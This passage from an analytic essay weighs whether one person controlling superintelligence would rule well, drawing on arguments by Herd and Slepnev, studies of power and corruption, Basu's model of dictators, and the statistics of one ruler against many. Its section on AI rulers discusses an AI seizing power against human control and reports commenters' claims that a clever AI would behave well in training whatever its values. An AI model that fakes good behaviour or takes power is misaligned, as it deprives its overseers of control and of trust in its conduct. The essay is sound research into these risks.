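Slepnev also says that charity is only one of the urges powerful people have, and that they enjoy lording it over others. He expects large differences in power to lead to more abuse than charity. In his view, rich countries would not still have so much easily preventable homelessness if people were naturally good enough for the argument from abundance to work. But helping the homeless in these countries means raising somebody's taxes, so the example shows that people care less about strangers than about fairly small sums of money, not that they would refuse to help if it cost them nothing.

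Much of Slepnev's pessimism is about competition among several rulers. Competitors can use up any amount of wealth trying to beat one another, and those who spend the least on ordinary people are likely to win. He concedes that a single benevolent ruler might provide plenty for everyone, so his doubt about a sole ruler is whether that ruler would be benevolent.

### Does safety make people better?

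In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd accepts that powerful people have usually behaved badly, but he blames the danger they were in rather than power itself. No ruler so far could prevent his own death. Most kings who lost their thrones risked torture and execution, often along with their families, and gaining more power usually meant facing fiercer competition for it. Because great power has always come with great danger, we can't easily learn from history which of the two made rulers worse.

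Herd therefore argues from psychology that "secure power probably purifies". He thinks that people's behaviour, and eventually their character, depends heavily on the situation they believe they are in, and that people change during their lives more than we usually suppose. A man who feels threatened becomes defensive and competitive, but one who is safe, rich and well informed has little to lose by being kind, and after enough years of kindness he may become kinder.

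The argument starts from the claim that nearly everyone, including most psychopaths, wishes other people more good than harm. Herd adds that happy people almost never abuse those in their power, and a ruler who wasn't happy could ask his AI how to become so. Critics would call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, but since they couldn't hurt him, Herd expects him to ask his AI whether they had a point. Most people would also rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy. On this view, the ruler might require only that everyone else celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour.

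Herd says that psychological research supports him only indirectly, because nobody has studied a person with secure and unlimited power. Tom Davidson makes a more limited version of the argument in his Forethought piece comparing human and AI takeovers. He expects the sort of person who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people. Such people often behave badly because it gets them something, so they might behave better once they had everything. But Davidson thinks humans are also more likely than AI systems to do evil out of sadism or revenge, and neither motive depends on being poor or afraid.

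### Serfs, cattle and sparrows

Herd's main historical example is the last period of serfdom in Russia, which he admits he knows about only from asking two AI models, Fable and Sol. On their account, the nobles were usually selfish and only rarely sadistic. Freeing the serfs would have ruined the nobles. They could have lowered the serfs' dues and labour at fairly small cost, but they didn't, and some of the worst abuse happened when a noble was close to bankruptcy. Nobles also competed for status, partly through the wealth they got from their serfs, so they had a strong reason to convince one another that serfdom was just.

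Herd concludes that the nobles gave their serfs' welfare a small but positive weight. If that is right, the argument from abundance applies, because a ruler who can help without giving up anything he could use needs to care only a little. But the example is weaker evidence that safety improves people. Bankruptcy made some nobles worse, yet the comfortable ones, whose serfs posed no day-to-day threat, still wouldn't give up a small part of their income to prevent a great deal of suffering.

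One reader of the essay replied that its evidence was "wishful thinking". The reader argued that nearly everyone is tempted to hurt others at times, and that bad people are those who give in when their own gain is tiny compared with the harm. On this view, rulers who tortured and raped only for profit or pleasure were bad in the ordinary way. Herd answered that he was describing a world in which nobody can profit from mistreating people, but this doesn't address pleasure. In his own example, sexual exploitation was probably common, and the nobles who did it weren't short of money. Herd says elsewhere in the discussion that an emperor who wasn't sadistic would prefer lovers who liked and respected him. Many would, but a ruler used to taking what he wanted might not notice whether his lovers liked or respected him.

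Herd also attributes past suffering to ignorance. He estimates that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did. The party chief in Ryazan, a Soviet region, kept a promise to Khrushchev to triple meat production by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed in the following years. Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which he blamed for eating grain, was another disastrous mistake. A ruler with an honest superintelligence would know how many cattle he had and what would happen if he killed the sparrows.

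However, as Herd acknowledges, his estimate depends on how he counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept. A better adviser wouldn't change a ruler who keeps exporting grain after learning that peasants are starving. Slepnev observes that British India had regular famines that killed many millions, and that they stopped when India became independent. Farming can't have improved that much overnight, but the government now answered to the people who would starve. If Slepnev is right about the cause, at least some famines came from indifference. An all-knowing adviser wouldn't prevent those, though abundance might, since the ruler could feed everyone without giving anything up.

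Slepnev thinks how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on the difference in power between them. His example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrific to the Congolese at the same time, so Leopold's character can't explain why he treated them differently. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, just as the United States wanted Native Americans' land, and that a ruler with superintelligence could get rubber or land without hurting anyone. The example fits both explanations, because the Congolese had less power than the Belgians and also had more that Leopold wanted to take.

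Herd has less to say about rulers who killed for an ideology. If Caplan is right that totalitarian governments used most of their brutality to remake ordinary people, being more secure wouldn't have removed their motive. Slepnev worries that even a ruler who sincerely wanted to help everyone might force gay people through conversion therapy or try to create a New Soviet Man. An ideologue who believes he is helping may become more ambitious once he no longer fears resistance.

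### Herd's odds

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as he wants. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 percent. He says these guesses are as unreliable as anyone else's intuitions, because he has spent limited time on the subject and found almost no other close analysis of it. He prefers a single ruler because he thinks giving many people superintelligence would be more dangerous, but he would rather nobody built it until we understand it better.

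The two ends of the range imply very different break-even points. At 90 percent, the bet breaks even when bad outcomes are nine times as bad as the good ones are good, the same as for Habryka's bet on Putin. At 99 percent, it breaks even when they are 99 times as bad. Herd is also predicting the long run, after decades or centuries of secure rule, and thinks the earlier years might be rough.

Herd calls a future good if both the beings living in it and many of the most thoughtful people alive today would approve of it. A ruler could easily meet the first condition by designing his subjects to approve, so the test depends mostly on the second. Herd's list of what could go wrong includes a basically good ruler who never recognises that AI systems can suffer, one who wants the universe empty so that he can be alone, and one who stops all further moral progress. Herd doubts that the last would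 be permanent, because the ruler would eventually get bored or curious.

### Comfort, reputation and the three-year-old

A commenter on the debate argued that comfort and safety make people complacent. On this view, people make moral progress mostly through hard work and painful feelings, which come from necessity and accident more often than from a decision to improve. Unhappy people try entertainment and shopping first and work on changing themselves only when those distractions stop working, but a superintelligence could keep them distracted indefinitely.

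The same commenter imagined giving this power to a three-year-old, who would get whatever he asked for, never face a challenge he hadn't requested and never mature unless he asked to. Hardly anyone would expect him to grow into a good man. An adult ruler would start out different from the child, because he has spent decades among people who could refuse him. The comparison becomes fairer as the centuries pass and those decades become a tiny part of his life.

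Herd assumes that a ruler with unlimited time would eventually ask to become wiser. The commenter answered that the ruler might first ask for something that made him stop wanting to. Suppose that each year he has a 2 percent chance of asking his AI to help him become a better person, and a 3 percent chance of changing himself in a way that permanently ends his interest in becoming better. One of these will almost certainly happen within a few centuries, but the chance that the request to become better comes first is 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent, and a longer life doesn't raise it.

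Herd finds it hard to believe that anyone would fill the universe with suburbs, or keep it empty except for his superyacht, and never change his mind. The commenter compared this disbelief to that of a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would live without God forever and never try worshipping him. A future may seem too dull to last only because the person imagining it doesn't share the ruler's tastes.

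Another commenter pointed out that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore keep interfering with culture and opinion to protect his reputation. Herd agreed this was a good point, but he thought such worries were far milder than the fear that rebels will torture your family. He also thought worrying about reputation might help, since the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want. If the ruler cared only about being admired, he could have his AI make everybody admire him, which Herd thinks needn't do much harm in itself.

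Whether the wish for approval makes the ruler kinder depends on whose approval he wants. Herd concedes that cruelty earns status in some groups. A democratic politician has to please a large part of the public, whereas a sole ruler can choose a few hundred companions and ignore everyone else. If those companions despise weakness, he may become harsher to impress them, even though none of them could harm him.

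### An honest adviser can still lead him

Herd expects most people who reflect in safety to arrive at roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", wanting everyone to be happy and free while keeping a generous share for their own projects. The commenter who imagined the three-year-old thought this far too specific. A ruler might reach this view if his AI held it and kept gently pointing out when he contradicted what he had said the day before. With enough prodding, he might decide to check on the rest of humanity and make them happier.

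But an AI could just as well tell him, correctly and without flattery, that he would be happier and more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity, Scientology, or a new ideology that an AI had designed to be as satisfying as possible. If the ruler asks how to be happy and fulfilled, as Herd suggests, there may be many true answers, and his future character will depend on which one the AI mentions first.

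This is a serious problem for Herd's view, because he relies on the adviser to keep the ruler's reflection on course. It also means that whoever trained the adviser may influence the future more than the ruler's own temperament does. Slepnev doubts that a ruler would accept an adviser with a conscience. He says rulers have always wanted yes-men, and now they want AI that won't second-guess them.

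Herd replied to the commenter that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that the average person's values, backed by great power and intelligence, would already produce good things for people, animals and conscious AI systems. On this view, the ruler only has to wish people slightly more good than harm and tell his AI to make their lives better, even if he doesn't care about consistency or moral truth. This claim is easier to defend, but it gives up much of what made the essay distinctive. If the ruler's values don't have to improve, safety matters only because it removes his reasons to hurt people, and the rest is the argument from abundance.

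In the essay, Herd uses "purify" sometimes to mean that the ruler becomes a better person, and sometimes to mean that the ruler's beliefs and values become more coherent. Herd accepts that greater coherence would be very bad in a ruler whose values were bad on balance.

### Goodwill and cruelty in the same man

When Herd presented an early version of the argument in an online discussion, someone objected that a person's goodwill and cruelty don't cancel out, because people can be tender towards those inside their moral circle and sadistic towards those outside it. On this view, it matters whom the ruler includes in his circle. He is especially unlikely to sympathize with people who hate him, and a great many people may hate a dictator.

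The earlier formulas show when this objection matters. If neither wish ever levels off, Herd is right that the balance decides everything. A ruler who gets one millionth of a unit of utility from each unit spent on kindness, and half a millionth from each unit spent on cruelty, will spend nothing on cruelty. But if both wishes level off, his utility might be ln(*s*) + 0.01 ln(*a*) + 0.002 ln(*c*), where *c* is what he spends on tormenting his enemies. His wish to be kind is still five times as strong as his wish to be cruel, but out of a trillion units, he spends about 9.9 billion on helping people and about 2 billion on hurting them. Whether that future is better than nothing depends on how heavily suffering counts against happiness.

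Billionaires' giving suggests that people's concern for others levels off, so the second formula may be closer to the truth. Herd, who doubts that people can hold a grudge for centuries, could reply that hatred fades. But the ruler will keep making new enemies unless everyone likes him.

He may also stop being psychologically human. In the same discussion, another participant expected a dictator to merge with his AI or redesign his own mind, and saw no reason to think he would keep the human habit of changing his values in response to good arguments. His moral circle might shrink instead of growing, as treating people like dolls made him more callous, or it might alternately grow and shrink. Herd answered that someone who was already fairly good would take care not to become someone he would now find horrifying. But a bad ruler could use the same precaution to avoid becoming better.

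### How to find out who is right

Researchers could test some of these disagreements by following the same people before and after a sudden gain, such as an inheritance or the sale of a company. If the argument from abundance is right, those who were already rich will give away most of the new money. If their concern for others levels off as quickly as their self-interest, they will give away about the same share as before. If they have selfish wishes that never level off, they may give nothing. It is hard to distinguish these cases using averages over all billionaires, because those averages mix different kinds of people.

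To separate the effects of danger from those of power, we would need cases in which one changed and the other didn't. Herd's theory implies that a ruler should become milder after defeating his last serious rival, while Slepnev's implies that he should become worse, because the gap between him and everyone else has grown. Comparing safe rulers with threatened ones isn't enough, because cruelty may itself put a ruler in danger. It would be better to follow one ruler over time and look especially at cruelty that neither benefited nor protected him.

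The adviser's influence would be the easiest to study by experiment. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to equally honest AI advisers with different outlooks, perhaps utilitarian, Confucian and Christian, and compare the volunteers' values after a year or two. If the groups moved towards the same view, Herd could be more confident that reflection has a natural end point. If each group moved towards its adviser's view, the ruler's choice of adviser might determine most of what followed. Researchers could also count how often comfortable people ask an AI, unprompted, whether their values are mistaken.

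No such study could last for centuries or include anyone who was completely secure. Even the richest volunteer could go to prison, so if he behaved well, it might be partly because other people could punish him.

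## Real autocrats: who gains sole power and what long rule does to them

Every ruler in history could have lost power, so none was quite the sole ruler of the thought experiment, but autocrats are the nearest real examples. Researchers have studied what autocrats are like, how power affects people in experiments, and what happens to rulers who stay for decades. Some of their findings should also hold for an immortal ruler who cannot be removed, but others depend on the fear of losing office.

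### Who rises

Psychologists can't easily give leaders like Vladimir Putin a personality questionnaire, so Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used a survey that asked scholars to rate the candidates in 81 elections around the world between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 scholars replied, about six for each of the 157 candidates. Nai and Toros selected fourteen successful candidates whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán, Duterte, Modi, Netanyahu and Trump.

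These fourteen averaged 3.05 for psychopathy on a scale from 0 to 4, while the other candidates averaged 2.15. Psychopathy here means callousness and lack of remorse within the normal range. The fourteen also scored higher for narcissism (3.39 against 2.77) and for Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people (2.83 against 2.18). They were less agreeable and less emotionally stable, though Putin was the calmest of them. All fourteen were on the political right, which explains part of the difference. Other right-wing candidates averaged 2.55 for psychopathy, and comparing the fourteen with them narrows the gap from 0.9 to 0.5.

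The ratings may mostly measure reputation. An expert who knows about the extrajudicial killings in Duterte's war on drugs will probably call him callous, and those killings are also a reason observers call him an autocrat. Nai and Toros never asked the experts who was an autocrat, but the problem remains because the experts and the observers knew the same facts. The experts leaned slightly to the left, and they judged each trait by only two statements. Their ratings agreed with those of students and often with newspaper descriptions, but the experts and the students may have read the same newspapers.

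The ratings also can't show whether callous people are more likely to gain power or whether power makes people callous, because Erdoğan, Orbán and Putin had all ruled for years before the experts rated them. The ratings don't show that autocrats are uniquely narcissistic either. Emmanuel Macron scored above 3.5 for narcissism, as Putin did, and the whole group of candidates scored higher on this trait than on any other.

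If ruthless people are more likely to win power, the sole ruler is more likely to be ruthless too, because he would begin his reign with whatever traits helped him win. But all fourteen of these leaders came to power through elections, and the sample leaves out countries such as China and North Korea. Someone who took over the world by force would have been selected in a different way. For example, a habit of insulting people may please voters but make generals refuse to follow him.

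### Power over other people's money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, assigned power at random to separate its effects from the traits of people who seek it. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders, each with one or three followers. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190, and the points were worth real money. A leader could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take 150 points and reduce the followers' total by 180.

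Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows the percentage of leaders in each experiment who took points from their followers. (The Swiss percentages are estimates from a statistical model.)

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
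| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders were more selfish when they had the fourth option. Having more followers made a large difference in Switzerland but none in the later experiment. Giurge and her co-authors had excluded fourteen leaders whose sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous, and when they put those leaders back, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are.

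The later experiment also tested how leaders thought about moral problems unrelated to the money, such as whether a doctor should give a dying patient an overdose of painkillers. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good than leaders with one, by about half a standard deviation. It is less clear whether this made them greedier, because the result depended on the statistical model and on which participants the researchers included.

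Bendahan and his co-authors ran a second experiment, with 168 leaders who each made fifteen decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should choose. Only 3 percent named the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. Some leaders then gained two extra followers after five rounds and the fourth option after ten. Among leaders who had not named the selfish option, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same never made a selfish choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power.

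Students who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at the start, but gaining power made them more selfish over time, much as it did the others. Power had a larger effect on people with more testosterone.

Some of this may have little to do with corruption. When a leader with one follower takes 50 points, that follower loses 60, but when a leader has three followers, each loses only 20, which feels much less like robbery. The fourth option also pays three times as much as the third, so it may tempt people whose character hasn't changed. A sole ruler would face both temptations in an extreme form. He could choose anything, and if he took a palace's worth of wealth from eight billion people, each of them would hardly notice. But the students wanted the money, and a ruler who already has more than he can use may not want anything his subjects own.

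### Does power change people or reveal them?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that the effect of power depends on a person's *moral identity*, which is how central being moral is to their view of themselves. In both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people who felt powerful acted more selfishly if their moral identity was weak and less selfishly if it was strong. They suggest that feeling powerful makes people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral issues and people with a weak one less alert.

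Their result is hard to reconcile with the Swiss experiment, in which honesty gave no protection, but the two teams measured different things. DeCelles and her co-authors studied how powerful people felt, whereas the Swiss leaders had real power over money. A person can also score well on a test of honesty without thinking of morality as central to who he is.

Other research supports the idea that power amplifies people's existing thoughts and traits. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes experiments in which students first came up with either positive or negative thoughts about cheating. The researchers' theory was that power makes people trust their own thoughts more, so it increases cheating in people who think well of it and reduces it in people who don't. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports on a review, led by Tyler Sabey,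 of more than 400 studies. The review found that power changes both how people feel and how they think, and that the feelings affect behaviour more. According to the business school, power amplifies emotion and whatever traits leaders already have.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. "State power" here means a temporary feeling of power, not the power of a government. The effect varied with whether other people could see the behaviour. The average could be close to zero because power makes kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish, or because a brief feeling of power in a laboratory has no effect on anyone, so this result doesn't establish that power amplifies character.

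Power may even free people to do good. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) distinguishes having control over others from having their respect. In experiments with 824 people, those in powerful roles were more willing than those in respected roles to harm their own reputation to help someone. In a separate study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more money anonymously, while those who felt more respected gave less. That study found only a correlation, and generous people may simply feel more powerful. But a sole ruler could certainly do something good even if everyone around him hated it, such as freeing the digital minds who serve his courtiers.

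All of these findings come from people who held a little power, often for less than an hour. If the amplifying effect is real and grows with the amount of power, the sole ruler's original character would matter more than anyone's ever has. It would then be more worrying that callous people tend to win power, because absolute power would make a callous ruler worse. A morally serious person would be a much safer choice, but we can't learn from the experiments whether he would stay that way for ten thousand years.

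### One more term

Daniel Ortega helped to overthrow the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza and later became a similar dictator himself. The economist Kaushik Basu, who in his student days had admired Ortega, met him in Managua in 2013 and was left wondering how such a change could happen. *The morphing of dictators* (Basu, 2023) offers an explanation that doesn't assume Ortega's character changed or was bad from the beginning.

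Basu imagines a leader who serves one term at a time. In each term, the leader chooses how much evil to do in order to stay in power. Basu writes this amount as *e*, a number between 0 and 1, and for simplicity lets *e* also be the leader's chance of keeping office. A term in power is worth *x* to him, and a term out of power is worth a smaller amount, *y*. Doing evil causes him remorse, *r*(*e*), which grows faster and faster as *e* increases. So he tries to make

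*xe* + *y*(1 − *e*) − *r*(*e*)

as large as possible. He does more evil until a little more would add as much remorse as it adds in expected benefit, which happens when *r*′(*e*) = *x* − *y*.

His mistake is to treat *y* as fixed. The crimes he commits this term will make it more dangerous to leave office after the next one, because he may face an investigation or prison. The next time he decides, *y* is lower, and the wider gap between *x* and *y* makes him willing to do more evil to stay, which lowers *y* again.

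For example, suppose a term in power is worth 10, a term out of power (*y*) is initially worth 6, and remorse is 20*e*². In his first term, the leader sets *e* at 0.1. If each percentage point of evil in one term takes 0.3 off the initial 6 in the next, *y* falls to 3 in his second term, and he sets *e* at 0.175. In his third term, *y* is 0.75 and he sets *e* at about 0.23. With enough terms, *e* would approach 0.4, even though his values stay the same.

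Basu compares this to a story about the economist George Akerlof, who had to post a parcel from India for his friend Joseph Stiglitz. Every morning the queue at the post office seemed so unpleasant that Akerlof put it off until the next day, and the parcel went unsent for a long time. Each delay made sense to him on the day, but he would never have chosen the whole series in advance. Similarly, a leader who could see his whole career at the start might prefer to serve one honest term and leave.

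In the example with three terms, a leader who does no evil gets 10 in his first term and 6 in each of the others, for a total of 22. The short-sighted leader can expect about 21.96, so he does slightly worse for himself and much worse for everyone else. Basu's proof makes this comparison, but it doesn't quite establish his stronger claim that a far-sighted leader may choose to do no evil at all. With these numbers, the leader's best level of evil in the first term is about 0.045, because a small crime causes very little remorse and makes leaving only slightly more dangerous. Doing no evil can be the best plan if a leader is punished for his crimes as soon as he loses office, which Basu allows for in a footnote.

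### What is left of the trap when nobody can remove him

Basu's mechanism works only if the ruler could lose office. A sole ruler stays in power whatever he does, so his payoff is *x* − *r*(*e*), and he does best by choosing no evil. To this extent the model is consistent with Herd's claim that secure power improves people, although only the ruler's behaviour improves. The model also assumes that he feels remorse. A secure ruler who felt none would have no reason to do evil or to avoid it.

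However, he may do much evil before he is secure. If he has to survive ten dangerous years, and then another twenty, he could go through the whole process Basu describes on his way to absolute power. Basu mentions that leaders may come to see their evil acts as hard decisions made for the good of the nation, and that advisers encourage this. These beliefs could easily outlast the danger. A ruler who has spent thirty years explaining why he had to imprison his critics may keep imprisoning them when they can no longer hurt him.

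Past crimes would also give him a reason not to step down. General Augusto Pinochet gave up power in Chile in 1990, and the authorities arrested him in 2004 over the murders and torture committed under his rule. A sole ruler with similar crimes would be safe only while he held power, so he might keep it even if he was tired of ruling. Living forever makes this worse. In Basu's model, a leader does no evil in his last term because he has no further term to win, but an undying ruler never has a last term. His successors could also imprison him for much longer than they could have imprisoned Pinochet.

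Basu's main remedy is an international rule that limits leaders' terms, which a sole ruler could ignore. He also considers offering dictators a safe way out, such as a castle on a Pacific island, but notes that some people might then become tyrants to get that reward. The threat of a trial may also deter milder candidates and leave the job to worse ones. A sole ruler might find it easier to arrange his own retirement. He could have his AI protect him permanently and then hand over everything else, though his successors would have to live with a former tyrant they couldn't punish.

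### Dictators who got better

Basu claims only that dictators tend to get worse, and he chose his examples, including Stalin, Castro, Mugabe and Gaddafi, because they illustrate that pattern. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2016), in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, point out that other dictators, such as Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, have improved remarkably. In their model, even a rational dictator can become trapped, because the more wrong he has done, the more useful further repression becomes. He may end up in a permanently repressive regime that he himself regrets.

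The opposition's actions can make a dictator crueller or push him towards reform, according to GSDRC's *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, a summary of the same research. Morgan Tsvangirai, who led the opposition in Zimbabwe, thought Mugabe's turning point came when Mugabe first lost a vote. A sole ruler never loses a vote, so he would lack this reason to become crueller, but also the pressure that can lead a dictator to reform.

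The model also implies that a dictator is more likely to go bad when he has more money to divert, for example from foreign aid or natural resources. An immortal ruler with sole power would be richer than any ruler before him, but if money makes dictators worse by making office more worth fighting for, the effect should be weaker when nobody can fight him for it.

### Deaths and years in office

When a leader dies of an illness or in an accident, the timing usually has little to do with the economy, so economists can compare growth before and after the death to see how much the leader mattered. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken did this in 2005 and found that leaders have a significant effect on growth in autocracies, but found no such effect in democracies.

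This fits the idea that a ruler's personality matters more when fewer people can stop him, and nobody can stop a sole ruler. But their method detects only whether a leader made a difference, not whether it was good. Later research suggests that when autocrats affect growth, they reduce it. Growth is also a narrow measure of how well someone rules, since a sole ruler with advanced AI could make everyone rich while treating digital minds terribly.

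Time in office seems to matter as well. In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden linked longer rule by dictators to worse economic performance in Africa and the Near East. This link may not mean that dictators govern worse the longer they rule, since weak institutions could both hurt the economy and make a dictator harder to remove.

Whether the decline would continue under an immortal depends on what causes it. If old rulers govern badly because their minds are failing, a ruler who doesn't age would avoid the problem, but he might not if the cause is that staff learn to tell a ruler only good news. Basu thinks Mao probably went a long time without learning that the Great Leap Forward had failed and was causing a famine. If he had been willing to listen, an honest AI would have told him.

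### If the ruler were an AI

The sole ruler might not be human. In a rough research note for Forethought on human and AI takeovers, Davidson expects the average AI to behave better than the average person. But the average person doesn't seize control of the world, so he also has to consider what the people and AI systems that would are like.

Whether a human or an AI that seized power would have worse values depends on how widely values vary. Suppose, for illustration, that we score values so that higher is better and humans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. We know much less about what future AI systems will want, so suppose our estimate for them averages 0.5 but has a standard deviation of 3. If scores follow a bell curve and only those below −2 try to take over, the humans who try will average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.7. In this example, the AI has better values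 than the human on average, but worse values if we know that it has seized power.

Davidson then qualifies this argument, saying that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their long-term aims are. Someone with excellent aims who cared only about results might seize power to achieve those aims. So if an AI seized power, we would learn that its developers had failed to make it accept human control, but they might still have succeeded in giving it decent values. If accepting human control and having decent values were completely unrelated, the AI systems that took over in the example would still average 0.5.

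The connection is probably closer in humans, because he expects anyone who seizes the world to have dark triad traits. He also thinks an AI would be less likely to make enormous mistakes, though a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, but says he isn't very confident in his methods or conclusions.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of Davidson's Forethought note raised several objections. One was that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well during training whatever its values, because good behaviour earns rewards, so that behaviour is weak evidence of what its values are. Another was that training often produces goals nobody intended, and an AI with such a goal might wipe out humanity, which hardly any competent human wants to do.

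Another commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred. The first commenter answered that most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. He also thought that even a few oppressed survivors would be far better than extinction, because their world might one day improve. That possibility is less comforting if the ruler never dies and nobody can overthrow him, since the survivors would have to wait for him to change his mind.

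Another commenter expected a human dictator to do most harm close to home. Few people care strongly about what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might be fairly good, with worse conditions in places he could easily communicate with and the worst where he lived. But many people have firm opinions about how everyone should live, and a ruler with a religious or political programme might spread it to every galaxy he could reach.

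Someone else preferred Stalin to an AI because humans have to sleep, want other people's approval and eventually die, leaving children who may be kinder. The reply was that a human with powerful AI might escape most of these limits. A ruler who never dies would not be succeeded by kinder children, and that prospect may be the best of these reasons for preferring a human.

The way control of AI can be gained also affects what sort of person gains it. One commenter imagined a company that considers its most powerful AI too dangerous to use but doesn't protect the files that contain it. The AI would end up with someone able and willing to break into a large company or a government, and the commenter thought such a person would probably do worse than an AI that took over. If the company guarded the files well, the AI would be more likely to stay with people who didn't have to steal it.

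Neither the thief nor the head of the company would have to rise the way Nai and Toros's fourteen leaders did. He wouldn't need voters, and with machines to fight for him he wouldn't need loyal generals either. Skill at winning crowds and holding allies together would matter less, and technical knowledge and access to the right computers would matter more. This might give a less brutal person a better chance of winning, but the winner wouldn't have had to persuade anyone to follow him. He might take over so quickly that he had few crimes to hide, whereas someone who fought his way up over thirty years would probably have many.

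## One ruler compared with many: how varied could long-run futures be?

Someone who stole a powerful AI might rule very differently from the head of the company that built it, so the long-run future could go many ways until one of them takes control. After that, the world may become much more uniform, because one person would decide how everybody lives.

Sole rule therefore affects two easily confused kinds of diversity. *Variety between futures* is how many different long-run outcomes are likely, as judged before anyone takes power. *Variety within a future* is how many cultures, kinds of mind and ways of living one outcome contains.

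### One person's taste

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a dictator whose global regime lasts forever. They think his society could be the best possible, the worst possible or anything in between, depending mostly on what he wants. The pressures that shape competing societies wouldn't push him towards any particular outcome. The range of possible futures therefore stays wide until someone takes control.

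How varied the future is then depends on the ruler's taste. One ruler might keep ten thousand planets, each with its own language and customs, for his own pleasure. Another might decide that one way of life is best and impose it everywhere. Even the first ruler would probably eliminate any planet whose people wanted to be rid of him, and he could lose interest in all of them after a million years.

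MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument against moral convergence makes it unlikely that the thief and the company head would reach the same moral view and act on it, so it probably matters which of them wins. It matters a great deal if rulers avoid learning what is right, because each then keeps the values he had when he took power.

Futures can look very different and still be about equally good. One ruler might fill the galaxies with shrines, another with untouched forests and a third with worshippers. Someone who thinks only happiness matters could regard all three as nearly worthless.

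### A hundred holders of power

Suppose each holder of power has an independent 10 percent chance of aiming at the good. Resources score 1 if their holder aims at the good and 0 if not. A sole ruler then has a 10 percent chance of producing a future worth 1 and a 90 percent chance of producing one worth 0. The expected value is 0.1, and the standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically fall from the average, is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3.

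If a hundred people each control a hundredth of the resources and don't trade, the expected value is still 0.1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.3 divided by √100, or 0.03. The chance that at least one of them aims at the good is 1 − 0.9^100, or over 99.99 percent.

| | One ruler | A hundred equal holders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Chance that nobody aims at the good | 90% | 0.003% |
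| Chance of scoring at least 0.5 | 10% | practically zero |

Dividing power among a hundred people makes the outcome much more predictable but no better on average. It also nearly rules out a mostly-great future, because at least fifty of them would have to aim at the good. Someone who cared only about reaching that threshold of 0.5 should therefore prefer a sole ruler.

The hope of reaching a target that shared rule can't reach seems a bad reason to want a single ruler. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A small group of well-meaning people could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 percent chance of creating a future worth 50 percent of the maximum. Alternatively, society could keep markets and democracy and be certain of 45 percent. If a failed coup produces nothing, the coup is worth only 10 percent on average, yet it is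 the only way to reach 50. Aiming for a target can therefore be a poor way to choose between gambles.

The hundred holders are much less safe if they make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they all rely on an AI adviser that wrongly tells them digital minds feel nothing, in which case none of them aims at the good. Otherwise, each has an independent 20 percent chance of aiming at the good. Each holder's overall chance is still 10 percent, and the expected value is still 0.1. But the standard deviation rises to about 0.10, and the chance that at least one holder aims at the good falls to 50 percent. If the holders always succeeded or failed together, having a hundred would be no different from having one.

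The calculation also assumes that a sole ruler is as likely as anyone else to aim at the good. If ruthless people are more likely to win sole power, the chance that the ruler aims at the good may be well below 10 percent, and dividing power would then also raise the average.

### Trading galaxies

Another way to raise the average is *moral trade*, an exchange in which parties with different values each get more of what they consider good. In the Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, so both groups get nearly everything they want.

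In the example of the hundred holders, suppose ten aim at the good, which requires as many happy beings as possible, and the other ninety care only about the Milky Way. The ten could then make such a trade, giving up their share of the Milky Way in exchange for everything beyond it. The Milky Way contains less than a ten-billionth of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, so the future's score would rise from 0.1 to almost 1.

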